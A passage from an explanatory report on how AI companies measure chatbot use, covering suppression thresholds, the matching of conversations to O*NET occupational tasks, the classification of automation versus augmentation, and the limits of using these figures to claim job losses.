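| Everything else | 5,000 | 200 | 4,800 | 50% | 51.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 9,400 | 100% | 100% |

The published share of legal questions is more than a third too low, and the share of programming is too high. Calculating the shares from all 10,000 conversations would correct the programming figure, but legal questions would still appear to be only 6%.

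Suppression usually removes a larger share of topics than of conversations. In Mehta's test, the 25-conversation minimum reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, a drop of about two fifths. The 22 suppressed clusters contained only about 7% of the planted strings, and presumably a similar share of the conversations. A reader would still get a fairly accurate idea of the largest topics.

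A fixed minimum also makes the results depend on the size of the sample. If a job task comes up once in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations will contain about 10 examples and four million about 40. With the minimum of 15 that the first Economic Index report used, the task would appear only in the larger sample. The number of tasks with reported AI use can therefore grow from one report to the next just because the provider sampled more conversations. Less common uses in small countries also fall below the minimum, so people there seem to use AI for fewer things than they do. In Signals, OpenAI leaves countries with too little data off its map.

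Clio's research outputs are also likely to understate misuse by a few heavy users, because a cluster must include a minimum number of accounts to be published. A single account that sends thousands of fraudulent requests could form a large cluster and still be left out of the results.

Anthropic sometimes merges small clusters instead of dropping them. This keeps the conversations in the total, but puts different activities under one description. Its staff also remove or edit some clusters by hand, for reasons that include privacy, safety and quality. In the three outside studies, they removed or edited 1.8–3.3% of the clusters, which contained 3.0–4.3% of the conversations. These clusters were larger than average, so the changes don't mainly affect rare topics.

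Adding noise to counts distorts totals less than suppressing small groups does. Suppose 40 related topics have 10 conversations each. A minimum of 25 conversations per topic would remove all 400. With noise at an ε of 1, each topic's count would typically be off by one or two, and the total by about nine. But systems that add noise often drop small groups too, as Urania does.

Suppressing a number doesn't always hide it. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low frustration" and 29% "medium frustration", and the only other category is "high", that category must contain one conversation. Anthropic accepts this in its published data unless it leads to one of the four harms. Providers can prevent it by suppressing a second category too, but this removes more data.

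When a category is missing, its true count could be anything from zero to just under the minimum. With a minimum of 100, a table with 50 missing categories could omit up to 4,950 conversations. Providers could reduce that uncertainty at little risk to privacy by publishing the total number of conversations they suppressed.

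## Matching conversations to the tasks of occupations

A cluster called "Edit commercial contracts" describes what people ask a chatbot for, while employment statistics count workers by occupation, such as lawyers and paralegals. Researchers connect the two by matching conversations to the O\*NET database. Most published figures about which jobs use AI depend on this step.

### How O\*NET describes work

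O\*NET covers over 900 occupations and describes each with a list of short task statements. The recent release 30.2 has 18,797 statements, or about 20 per occupation. The database also includes surveys in which workers report whether a task is part of their job and how often they do it, and rate its importance from 1 to 5. Researchers use these ratings to give central tasks more weight than marginal ones, though some ratings are missing. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, found importance ratings for 17,951 of the statements and none for 26 occupations.

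Task statements are written for particular occupations, so O\*NET also links them to broader work activities that many occupations share. O\*NET groups about 2,000 detailed activities into 332 intermediate ones, and those into 41 generalized ones. In an example from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), the task of compiling financial data for quarterly budget reports belongs to the detailed activity "Prepare financial documents, reports, or budgets" and the generalized activity "Documenting/Recording Information".

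A researcher has to choose one of these levels. Task statements give the most information about whose work a conversation resembles, but there are too many for a model to compare at once. The 332 intermediate activities are a manageable number, but each may match dozens of occupations.

### One task or several activities

Anthropic matches conversations to task statements by having Claude work down a hierarchy. Handa and colleagues used Clio's method for building hierarchies to arrange 19,530 task statements under 474 middle categories and 12 top ones. They then asked a small Claude model whether each conversation possibly involved an occupational task, and dropped those that didn't. For each remaining conversation, Claude chooses the best top category, then the best middle category within it, and then the best task within that. It compares about 40 options at each of the two lower levels,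 which is far easier than choosing from the full list. But if Claude chooses the wrong top category, it can't reach the right task.

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft match each conversation to any number of O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities. GPT-4o first summarises the user's goal and the AI's action, phrasing each like an O\*NET activity. Software then ranks the 332 activities by their similarity to these summaries. GPT-4o goes down the ranking 20 activities at a time and marks whether each one matches, which takes 17 prompts for the user's goal and another 17 for the AI's action. When the researchers add up the results, they divide each conversation equally among its activities, so a conversation with four activities adds a quarter to each.

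OpenAI labels each message with one activity. Chatterji and colleagues used the 332 intermediate activities, and OpenAI's *Data dictionary* lists a label from the same level in its regular data releases. For a later study of workers, OpenAI switched to the roughly 2,000 detailed activities. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* reports that the labeling model could use up to nine earlier messages as context.

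| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | Conversation | Conversation | Message |
| List | 19,530 tasks | 332 activities | 332 or about 2,000 activities |
| Labels | One | Any number, separately for user and AI | One |

Anthropic's method gives the most detail about the kind of work, but its single label ignores everything else in the conversation. This seems to have little effect on the overall totals, since Handa and colleagues got similar results when they allowed up to three tasks per conversation. Microsoft's method records the other activities too, but requires many more prompts. OpenAI's method handles changes of subject best, but a long conversation about one piece of work can contribute many messages to the totals.

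It is also hard to infer a user's occupation from broad activities. "Getting Information" and "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" were among the five most common activities in nearly all occupations, according to a passage from the ChatGPT study quoted in the blog post *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*. A researcher who saw only those labels couldn't tell a manager's messages from an engineer's.

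### How reliable the matches are

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand. They judged the top category acceptable in 95.3% of cases, the middle category in 91.3% and the task in 86%, so each level adds errors in roughly one conversation in twenty. With a sample that small, the true figure for tasks could plausibly be between 80% and 91%. The conversations may not be typical, because they came from users who had sent feedback, whose conversations Anthropic's privacy policy allows staff to read.

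Microsoft's figures look much worse. Three of the researchers labelled 195 conversations and kept 100 for the final test. Agreement beyond chance (κ) was about 0.51 between the humans and 0.40 between the humans and the model. Raw agreement was well over 90%, but that isn't informative, because only a few percent of the possible matches were real and a program that always answered "no match" would also have scored over 90%.

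The two tests can't be compared directly. Anthropic's researchers judged whether the label Claude had chosen was acceptable, so any acceptable task counted as correct. Microsoft's researchers chose labels without seeing the model's answers, and every difference counted against the model. Microsoft's test is harder and gives a better idea of how much the results would change with another labeller. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities, and say that many cases have no right answer. Anthropic's list has almost sixty times as many categories, so its boundaries are probably even less clear.

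### The user's goal and the AI's action

In 40% of the Copilot conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no activity in common. For example, when a user asks for help with a computer that has stopped working, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem, while the AI's action is to advise someone on using technology. Sometimes the two are the same, as when a user asks for a spelling check and the AI corrects the text.

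Some of the 40% follows from GPT-4o's instructions, which define asking for technical support and providing it as different activities. Labelling errors probably add to it, because mistakes in either list will reduce the overlap. But the largest differences make sense. In an earlier version of the paper, buying goods or services was 118 times as common among user goals as among AI actions, and training people to use equipment was 16 times as common among AI actions as among user goals.

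A method that gives each conversation only one label can't distinguish the task the user is working on from what the AI did to help. If a restaurant cook asks for a sauce recipe, a single label may record AI use in cooking, although the AI only explained how to make the sauce and the cook still has to make it.

Microsoft later applied nearly the same procedure to its workplace chatbot. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that users pursued an average of 1.68 activities per conversation, while the AI performed 3.26. Both figures are just over half those for the consumer product, perhaps because requests at work are narrower, but the AI still performed about twice as many activities as users pursued.

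### Microsoft's applicability score

Tomlinson and colleagues combine their labels into a score for each occupation, which they call AI applicability. For occupation i, the score based on user goals is:

score = Σⱼ [fⱼ ≥ 0.0005] × cⱼ × sⱼ × wᵢⱼ

The sum covers every intermediate activity j that the occupation performs. The terms are:

- Coverage: the bracket is 1 if activity j has a share fⱼ of at least 0.05% of all activity in the sample, and 0 if it doesn't.
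- Completion: cⱼ is the share of conversations with that activity in which a classifier judged that the AI had completed the user's task.
- Scope: sⱼ is the share of those conversations in which the AI showed an ability that would help with at least a moderate part of the work in that activity. GPT-4o rates this on a six-point scale from "none" to "complete".
- Weight: wᵢⱼ is the importance of the activity to the occupation, calculated from O\*NET's ratings.

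Suppose an occupation has three activities, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first is common in the logs, with a completion rate of 0.9 and a scope of 0.6, so it adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27. The second is also common, with a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5, so it adds 0.12. The third makes up only 0.03% of activity and adds nothing. The occupation's score is 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.39.

The researchers calculate a second score from the AI's actions and average the two scores. For the second score, they give less weight to activities that include physical tasks, which a text chatbot can't perform. In an earlier version of the paper, without this adjustment, interpreters and translators ranked first, with a coverage of 0.98, a completion rate of 0.88, a scope of 0.57 and a score of 0.49.

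The scores depend heavily on the 0.05% threshold, so a score of 0.49 doesn't mean that AI can do 49% of a translator's job. The researchers tried other thresholds and looked at how many workers had at least half of their tasks, weighted by importance, represented in the data. Almost no one did at a threshold of 1%, and almost everyone did at 0.01%. The researchers picked 0.05% because it left the fewest occupations with all or none of their activities covered. The order of the occupations hardly changes with the threshold, so they recommend using the score only for comparisons.

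The completion and scope terms are also rough. People barely agree on whether a chatbot completed a task, and the researchers' own scope ratings differed by about one point on the six-point scale. Averaging over many conversations helps, since activities with high completion rates tended to get more thumbs-up ratings, with a correlation above 0.75.

Some of the rankings are hard to believe. Passenger attendants came third in the earlier version, mainly because their work includes providing information to customers, which Copilot often does. The researchers acknowledge that their method may over-extrapolate here, since helping a passenger on board is different from answering a question in a chat window. Food preparation and serving also scored higher than legal work, at 0.18 compared with 0.13. Specialised activities are rare in the logs, so occupations built around them can fall below the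 threshold even if a chatbot would be good at the work.

The scores agree fairly well with an earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues that asked people which tasks a language model could speed up by half. The correlation across occupations was 0.73. But both studies rely on O\*NET, so they would share any errors in its description of an occupation.

### How much of an occupation appears in the logs

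Anthropic's best-known measure is simpler. Handa and colleagues counted a task as covered if it passed their threshold of 15 conversations from five accounts, and then calculated what share of each occupation's tasks was covered.

| Share of tasks with some Claude use | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| At least 10% | 57% |
| At least 25% | 36% |
| At least 50% | 11% |
| At least 75% | 4% |

Physical therapists were at 25%. Claude conversations matched their tasks in research and patient education, but not hands-on treatment.

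In the Economic Index report of January 2026, Appel and colleagues wrote that 49% of jobs had seen AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. The figure in early 2025 was 36%, but the increase doesn't necessarily mean that use grew rapidly, because the new figure combines all of the reports so far. A task that passed the threshold once is still counted, so the percentage cannot fall.

Coverage can grow this way even if people's behaviour doesn't change. A task that comes up ten times in an average million conversations has about an 8% chance of reaching 15 by luck in any one sample of a million, and about a 29% chance of doing so at least once in four samples. Thousands of O\*NET tasks are rare in the logs, so some will reach 15 by luck in each sample. Some of the rise is probably real, since people were using Claude for more things, but the published figures don't show how much. Anthropic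 could settle this by publishing the coverage in the November 2025 sample alone.

Coverage also doesn't measure how unevenly people use AI across tasks. The November sample included over 3,000 tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of Claude.ai conversations, up from 21% in January 2025. In API traffic, the top ten rose from 28% to 32% between August and November. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6% of Claude.ai conversations. That is about 60,000 conversations in a sample of a million, but a task with 15 conversations counts as much towards coverage.

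Rare tasks can have a large effect on other results too. Appel and colleagues estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, counting only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a million. The estimate would have been about 5 points if they had included every task with at least 15.

Copilot use became more varied over the months that Tomlinson and colleagues studied. Three quarters of what users wanted fell into 20 activities in January 2024 and 28 by September. This moved more activities above the 0.05% threshold and raised the applicability scores.

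### Counting tasks and counting hours

A count of tasks treats each one as an equal part of the job. If a physiotherapist works 40 hours a week on five tasks, and three of them appear in a provider's logs, the count gives three-fifths of the job, regardless of how many of the 40 hours those three tasks take.

| Task | Hours a week | In the logs? | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating patients | 24 | No | – |
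| Recording treatments | 8 | No | – |
| Answering patients' emails | 5 | Yes | 80% |
| Writing exercise handouts | 2 | Yes | 80% |
| Reading research | 1 | Yes | 70% |

AI covers three of the job's five tasks, or 60%, but those tasks take up 8 of its 40 hours, or 20%. Multiplying each task's hours by its success rate gives 4 + 1.6 + 0.7 = 6.3 hours, or about 16% of the total.

Weighting by time can also raise the figure. If logs show AI use in only one of a clerk's five tasks, but that task takes 30 hours of a 40-hour week, coverage is 20% by count and 75% by time.

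Appel and colleagues made this kind of calculation for real occupations. They calculated "effective AI coverage" by multiplying each task's share of a worker's time by Claude's success rate on it and adding up the results. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appeared in the data, but their score was one of the highest because one of those two, entering data from source documents, takes up most of their day. Half of microbiologists' tasks were covered, but their score was lower than that share suggested because the covered tasks did not include the laboratory work that takes the most time.

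These weights are also estimates, because O\*NET's surveys record how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Anthropic had Claude estimate the hours and also judge its own success.

The choice of weights may matter less for general patterns than for single occupations. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares several measures of exposure to AI, including one by Massenkoff and McCrory that weights tasks by time. Massenkoff and McCrory reported that the weighting made little difference to their estimates. Their measure averages only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most occupations have little coverage, and weighting changes little for them. But someone studying data entry would reach the wrong conclusion without the weights.

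Even with time weights, these figures don't measure how much time people spend using AI. The physiotherapist's 20% means only that tasks filling a fifth of the week appear somewhere in the logs.

Shares of conversations are just as easy to misread. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of the Claude conversations that Handa and colleagues matched, while people in those occupations are about 3.5% of the American workforce. The first number measures what Claude users ask about, not how much of a programmer's week involves AI. If a programmer has 20 conversations in a week and 15 are four-minute conversations about debugging, then debugging is 75% of the conversations but one hour of work. Lee and colleagues also point out that conversations and tasks don't correspond one-to-one, since one task may take several sessions and one session may cover several tasks.

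### Whose work the match describes

O\*NET describes what workers do, but many of the people in the logs aren't working. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matches WildChat conversations to O\*NET tasks and tells the model to include any task where the core skill overlaps. The prompt's example takes a request to calculate an equilibrium constant, which is a typical chemistry homework question, and matches it to a professional task of calculating amounts of chemicals.

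Homework can distort the figures for a whole group of occupations. Conversations matched to education and library work rose from 9% to 15% of Claude.ai use between January and November 2025. According to Appel and colleagues, the category consists mostly of help with coursework and the preparation of teaching materials, so much of the rise could have come from students rather than teachers.

Researchers have reasons for keeping these conversations. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of their conversations weren't for work even after screening, but argued that most of these still corresponded to occupational tasks. Planning a holiday for yourself, for example, is similar to what a travel agent does for a client. Tomlinson and colleagues add that guessing the most likely user each time would introduce a different error. Most people who ask for a recipe are cooking at home, so if a classifier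 always guessed "home cook", chefs would appear never to use AI.

Both arguments work if the aim is to find out what AI can help with, but they don't support claims about who uses AI on the job, and people often read published figures as such claims.

OpenAI has tested how well a task indicates the user's occupation. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, matched over 800,000 work-related messages to detailed activities and compared those activities with the roles users had stated when signing up for a business account. About 61.5% of the messages concerned generic work, such as writing emails, that is common to many occupations. Another 21.8% matched the sender's own occupation, and 16.8% matched a different one. Among messages specific to an occupation, inferring the sender's job from the task would have been wrong 43.5% of the time. The error rate would have been 77% for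 customer service staff and 75% for designers.

Chin and Richmond interpret this as evidence that AI lets people take on work outside their usual roles. That may explain some of the pattern, but matching errors would produce it too. Of the marketing staff's messages that were matched to customer service, 71% were labelled as discussing goods or services with customers. A marketer's message about writing a product description could easily get that label, even though it is ordinary marketing work. The study also covers only eight broad groups of American workers. Whichever explanation is right, it is still the best available evidence that task labels are a poor guide to people's jobs.

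A related problem arises when several occupations share a task statement, because Handa and colleagues divide its conversations equally among them. Suppose 300 conversations match a task shared by an occupation with 900,000 workers and one with 10,000. Each gets 150, which makes use per worker look 90 times as high in the smaller occupation. Dividing the conversations in proportion to employment would avoid this, but would assume that workers in both occupations use AI equally. Many other statements differ only slightly between occupations, and the model's choice among them determines which occupation gets the whole conversation.

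Microsoft's score gives every occupation that performs an activity full credit for it, instead of dividing the credit among them. As a result, customer questions in a chat window raised the score of passenger attendants.

### Work missing from the list

O\*NET changes slowly, so it lacks tasks that AI has recently created, such as checking the work of a team of AI agents. Conversations about new work will tend to be matched to the most similar existing task, making that task appear to be growing. Handa and colleagues suggest that grouping conversations without a fixed list of tasks could reveal such work. Chin and Richmond expect the problem to get worse, because if people use AI to take on parts of each other's jobs, O\*NET's descriptions will become less accurate even for existing tasks.

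O\*NET has never listed some kinds of work. Tomlinson and colleagues mention housework and volunteering, which it omits because they aren't occupations. They also point out that the work of connecting one task to the next is part of a job's value, though no task statement describes it. This may be much of a project manager's job, so covering all of the manager's listed tasks would still miss part of it.

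O\*NET also describes American jobs. For this reason, Tomlinson and colleagues used only conversations from the United States, whereas Anthropic matches conversations from around the world, and only about a fifth of Claude use is American. Some occupations are divided differently in other countries. In England, for example, solicitors and barristers share the work that O\*NET assigns to lawyers. Even when job titles match, the ratings of importance and frequency come from surveys of American workers, so applying them to nurses in India means assuming that they spend the day as American nurses do. The error is probably small for programming, which is similar everywhere, and larger for law, teaching and public administration.

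## Deciding whether a conversation counts as automation

Matching a conversation to an O\*NET task doesn't show how the user and the AI divided the work. A paralegal might have Claude draft a contract, or write the contract and have Claude check it, and both conversations could match the same task. Economists distinguish automation, where technology replaces people's labour, from augmentation, where it makes their labour more valuable. Anthropic labels each conversation to try to capture this difference.

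### The five patterns

Handa and colleagues defined five patterns of collaboration and counted two of them as automation and three as augmentation.

| Pattern | What the user does | Example | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over the whole task | Has Claude format a technical document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Mainly reports what happened when they tried the result | Pastes in an error message from a program, then the next one | Automation |
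| Task iteration | Refines the AI's work over several messages | Has a marketing strategy drafted, then asks for concrete metrics | Augmentation |
| Learning | Tries to understand something | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Has their own work checked | Asks whether the logic of a database query is right | Augmentation |

Claude reads each transcript and picks the most representative pattern, or the most frequent one if there are several. If someone asks four questions about tenancy law and then has Claude write to the landlord, the conversation will probably count as learning, and therefore as augmentation, even though Claude wrote the letter alone. The prompt tells Claude to answer "None" liberally when it is unsure, but only 3.9% of conversations ended up without a pattern in August 2025, and 3.0% in November.

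Handa and colleagues checked 150 labels by hand and agreed with 90.7% of them. With a sample that size, the true figure could plausibly be between 85% and 94%. Confusing learning with validation doesn't change the totals for automation and augmentation, because both count as augmentation. Confusing a feedback loop with task iteration does, because only the feedback loop counts as automation. These two are easy to confuse because in both the user sends several messages about the same piece of work. They differ in whether those messages report a result or express a preference.

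Anthropic has changed how it describes this border. In its 2025 prompt, the user in a feedback loop mainly passes on feedback from outside the chat, such as an error message. In its June 2026 report, a request for a more casual email also counts as a feedback loop. If the classifier's instructions changed in the same way, a lot of ordinary redrafting that used to count as augmentation now counts as automation.

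### Claude.ai from 2024 to 2026

| Data from | Automation on Claude.ai | Augmentation on Claude.ai | Automation in the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 43%, later restated as 41% | 57%, later restated as 56% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Sharply lower |

The first report's figures add up to 100%, apparently because they exclude conversations that fitted no pattern. Appel and colleagues included those conversations when they restated the figures in January 2026.

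In the August 2025 data, automation overtook augmentation for the first time, as directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the total. Appel and colleagues suggested that models had become better at producing what users wanted on the first attempt, or that users had learned to trust them with whole tasks. They also found that the result depended on which model labelled the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 classed 49% of the August conversations as automation, while the older Sonnet 3.7 classed 45% of the same conversations as automation. By Sonnet 3.7's labels, augmentation would still have been ahead unless more than 10% of conversations fitted neither category. Directive use rose with either model's labels and across many occupations, so the increase was probably real, but the evidence that automation had overtaken augmentation was much weaker.

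Three months later, automation had fallen four points, back to 45%, and directive use had fallen to 32%. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. They had also switched the labelling model again, to Sonnet 4.5. They describe the effect of such switches as modest, but the fall in automation is the same size as the gap between the two models in August.

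The change in February 2026 was even smaller, with Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) giving 44% automation and 53% augmentation. Automation on Claude.ai stayed between 41% and 49% over fourteen months, and changing the labelling model can by itself shift the figure by half that range. The figures are good evidence that somewhat less than half of Claude.ai conversations fit Anthropic's definition of automation, but they don't reliably show a trend.

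In the February data, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks, and more likely to refine the results with Claude. This also weakens the case that growing trust in the model caused the August rise. If people delegated more as they came to trust it, experienced users should be the most directive. Early adopters may differ from newcomers in other ways, however, so the finding doesn't prove that individuals delegate less over time.

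### The fall in API automation

Some of the high automation rate in the API is expected, because no one is there to collaborate when a company's program sends Claude thousands of emails to sort. But the format of the data probably raises the rate too. Each API record contains one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, and Anthropic can't link it to the records before and after it. If a person spends an hour refining a document through an app built on Claude, the work may appear as a series of separate instructions.

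Anthropic's March 2026 report, which covers the February data, charts the sharp fall in API automation in its appendix, but the main text gives neither the new percentage nor a reason. PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. Anthropic doesn't say that directly, but it does say that Claude Code, which splits coding work into many small calls, had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. A single call from the middle of a coding session looks less like a delegated task than a request to sort an email does. The growth of Claude Code, a change in product mix of the kind described earlier, could therefore have lowered the automation rate even if no customer automated less.

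Anthropic also reports that augmentation in the API rose only slightly. Every record is automation, augmentation or neither, so if automation fell sharply, many more records must have been neither. For example, if automation had dropped from 75% to 60% while augmentation rose from 22% to 24%, the unclassified share would have grown from 3% to 16%. This would be consistent with the Claude Code explanation, because small fragments of coding sessions often lack the context needed to choose a pattern. Much of the fall in automation would then reflect conversations that the classifier couldn't label.

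Other results in the same report make it unlikely that businesses were automating less. The shares of two automated uses, sales outreach and monitoring financial markets, had at least doubled in three months. Anthropic also describes coding as moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated workflows in the API.

The main text of the June 2026 report gives no overall automation rate. The report also combines chat with Cowork, so a new rate wouldn't be directly comparable with the earlier ones for Claude.ai. Anthropic instead calculated the share of automated sessions for each person in its survey of Claude users. People with a higher share reported that AI could already do more of their work, which suggests that the label reflects a real difference in how people use Claude. Among people in similar occupations, the share was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men.

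### Short requests, long conversations and agents

A lawyer who spends all day writing a brief might ask Claude in one line to put the citations in a standard format. That conversation is directive and counts as automation, although the lawyer did almost all the work. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that automating a simple step can augment the person in charge of the larger job.

The opposite error, counting a conversation as augmentation when it replaces someone's work, may matter more for employment. Suppose a shop owner spends two hours refining an advertising campaign with Claude instead of hiring a freelance copywriter. The exchange counts as task iteration, and so as augmentation. That fairly describes the owner's experience, but the copywriter has lost a commission. Learning conversations can also replace a paid tutor.

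More than half of the Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 weren't for work. Handa and colleagues found that directive conversations included a lot of schoolwork, such as geometry problems. When a student has Claude do their homework, the conversation adds to the automation rate, even though no worker would have been paid to do that work.

Agents make the label even harder to interpret. A blog post that took many rounds of chat would probably count as task iteration, while one written from a single prompt in Claude Code would count as directive. Yet the person using Claude Code might have edited the post heavily in another program, or might have published it without reading it. An agent can also work for hours after one short instruction. In all these cases, a classifier that focuses on how the person phrases requests and responds to the AI has very little information to use.

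*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) defines automation by whether a person checks the result. Suppose a data scientist asks an AI for a report, and the AI fetches the data, analyses it and writes the text. The data scientist reads only the finished report. Under this definition, the AI automated the fetching and the analysis, because no one checked the output of those steps, but only augmented the writing. Anthropic's classifier would probably label the whole conversation directive.

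This definition is closer to what economists mean by automation, but it is hard to apply to chat logs because people often check results outside the chat. Anthropic's labels also don't reflect where a task comes in a sequence of work. Demirer and colleagues therefore combined automation and augmentation and looked only at whether people used AI for a task.

### Measuring autonomy, success and difficulty

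In January 2026, Appel and colleagues added measures of how complex the task is, what skills it takes, what it is for, how much autonomy Claude has and whether Claude succeeds. They had Claude answer nine questions about each conversation. The table shows the averages for all Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and for two clusters.

| Measure | All conversations | Software development | Personal life and everyday tasks |
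|---|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Time needed with AI | 15.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
| More than one task in the conversation | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| User could have done the task alone | 88% | 82% | 96% |
| Education needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Education needed to understand the response | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.4 years |
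| For work | 46% | 64% | 17% |
| Autonomy, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Successful | 67% | 61% | 78% |

Most of these figures are guesses about things the log doesn't record. No one timed the users, so Claude has to estimate from the text how long a competent professional would have taken. For the two time questions and the autonomy question, it writes out its reasoning first, because this made its answers noticeably more accurate. It answers the other six questions directly.

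The researchers compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had sent as feedback, then reworded or dropped the questions that performed poorly. For success, Claude's answers to a simple question matched the human ratings better than its answers to a detailed one. The researchers also found that Claude's time estimates correlate with the actual time spent on software tasks, and that prompts for occupations with more graduates take more education to understand. These checks support comparisons, such as software tasks taking longer than personal ones, but they don't show that the average task would take 3.1 hours. Appel and colleagues warn against treating any of the measures as exact.

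Autonomy measures how much Claude decides for itself, which the automation label doesn't capture. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, since the user hands over the whole task, but it leaves Claude few decisions to make. The two measures don't always rise together. In November, API traffic was much more automated than Claude.ai traffic but gave Claude less autonomy. Between November and February, autonomy on Claude.ai rose slightly while automation fell by a percentage point.

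By June 2026, Anthropic had compared Claude's autonomy across kinds of output and found it lowest for calculations, translations and simple questions and answers, and among the highest for apps, games and presentations. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because autonomy was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code among sessions that used Sonnet. These differences make autonomy a better guide than the automation label to how much judgement people are delegating, though it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the result.

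A more basic weakness of the success measure is that Claude judges its own work from the transcript alone, so it may count a persuasive but wrong answer as a success. It rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations as successful but only 49% of API records. Appel and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people on Claude.ai can correct mistakes as they go. It could also arise because an API record that shows a single exchange from the middle of a job may look like a failure even if the job was later completed.

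Users' choices affect the success rate too. In the API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those of five hours or more, and the trend line reached 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the trend line had to be extrapolated to about 19 hours to reach 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests models on a fixed set of software tasks, put the equivalent figure for Sonnet 4.5 at two hours. People tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to manage, and in a chat they can break long ones into steps. A high success rate therefore doesn't mean Claude could do a random selection of the tasks in someone's job.

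Even so, a rough estimate of success is better than assuming that every attempt works. When Appel and colleagues allowed for failures, their estimate of AI's contribution to annual labour productivity growth fell from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points.

### Asking, doing and expressing

The closest label in OpenAI's data records whether the user is asking for information, requesting a piece of work ("doing") or just expressing something in each message. In the 2025 study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing.

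The distinction between doing and asking only partly matches the one between automation and augmentation. They match for directive requests, which are doing, and mostly for learning, which is mostly asking. Task iteration is also mostly doing, because "make it shorter" requests more work, but Anthropic counts it as augmentation. Validation could be asking or doing, depending on whether the user asks if a query is correct or tells the AI to fix it.

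Suppose two providers have identical sets of 100 conversations, all of equal length: 30 directive, 10 feedback loops, 25 task iteration, 30 learning and 5 validation. Anthropic's method gives an automation rate of 40%. If all the validation messages are questions, OpenAI's method classifies 65% of messages as "doing". If each provider used a different method, comparing the two figures would suggest that one provider's users delegate far more, although the conversations are the same.

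OpenAI's method labels a request to write an email as "doing", however many revisions follow. This is simpler in that the classifier doesn't have to decide whether the revisions amount to collaboration. But it also gives the same label to someone who accepts the first draft and someone who spends an hour rewriting it with the AI.

### Tasks with no usable label

Researchers outside Anthropic work with its published totals, which lack labels for many tasks. For each O\*NET task, the first dataset gives the percentage of conversations in each of the five patterns and in a sixth category, "filtered". According to Demirer and colleagues, filtered conversations are those that Anthropic couldn't classify or whose pattern it withheld for privacy. For 1,066 of the 3,364 tasks, or almost a third, all conversations were filtered.

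Demirer and colleagues treated these tasks as manual, meaning done without AI, while acknowledging that people had used Claude for every one of them. Counting them as AI-assisted would have increased the number of AI-assisted tasks by 46%, from 2,298 to 3,364. The researchers argue that leaving them out makes their results conservative. That may be true for their question, but anyone using the same classification to count tasks done without AI would overcount them.

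They labelled each of the other tasks automation or augmentation, whichever accounted for more of its unfiltered conversations. This hides some very close results. Managing large databases was 48.2% augmentation and 47.9% automation, so it was labelled augmentation. Discussing insurance claims with clients was also labelled augmentation, because 45% of its conversations were learning and the other 55% were filtered out.

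Filtering can also reverse a label. In later reports, Anthropic withholds any combination of categories with fewer than 15 conversations. Suppose it applied the same rule to each pattern within a task, and a task had 45 conversations: 16 directive, 1 feedback loop, 10 task iteration, 10 learning and 8 validation. The last three patterns are augmentation and make up 62% of the conversations, but each falls below the minimum. The published data would show 36% directive and 64% filtered, so a researcher following the majority rule would label the task automation. Since Anthropic divides augmentation into three patterns and automation into two, filtering probably makes some of the rarer tasks look more automated than they are.

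## From usage figures to claims about lost jobs

In Appel and colleagues' 2025 data, 77% of recorded requests from customers' programs to Claude counted as automation. Landymore's article for the news site Futurism, *Anthropic Report Finds Dire News About AI’s Effects on Job Market*, reported that 77% of businesses using Claude showed signs of automation, and that companies were mainly using AI to automate jobs. The original figure is a share of requests, not of businesses or jobs. One company can contribute thousands of requests, and a request may cover only a small task, such as sorting an email.

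Displacement means a fall in employment, hiring or pay for a kind of worker because AI does the work. A high automation share leads to displacement only if several other things are true:

- The users work in the occupation, or would otherwise have paid someone who does.
- The AI's output replaces time that an employer or client was paying for.
- Customers don't respond to lower costs by buying enough extra work to fill that time.
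- The remaining tasks aren't enough to keep the job going.

### Whose time the AI replaces

Suppose a provider matches 1,000 conversations a week to translators' tasks and labels 800 of them as automation. If a translator would need half an hour for each, they seem to replace 400 hours of work a week, or ten full-time jobs.

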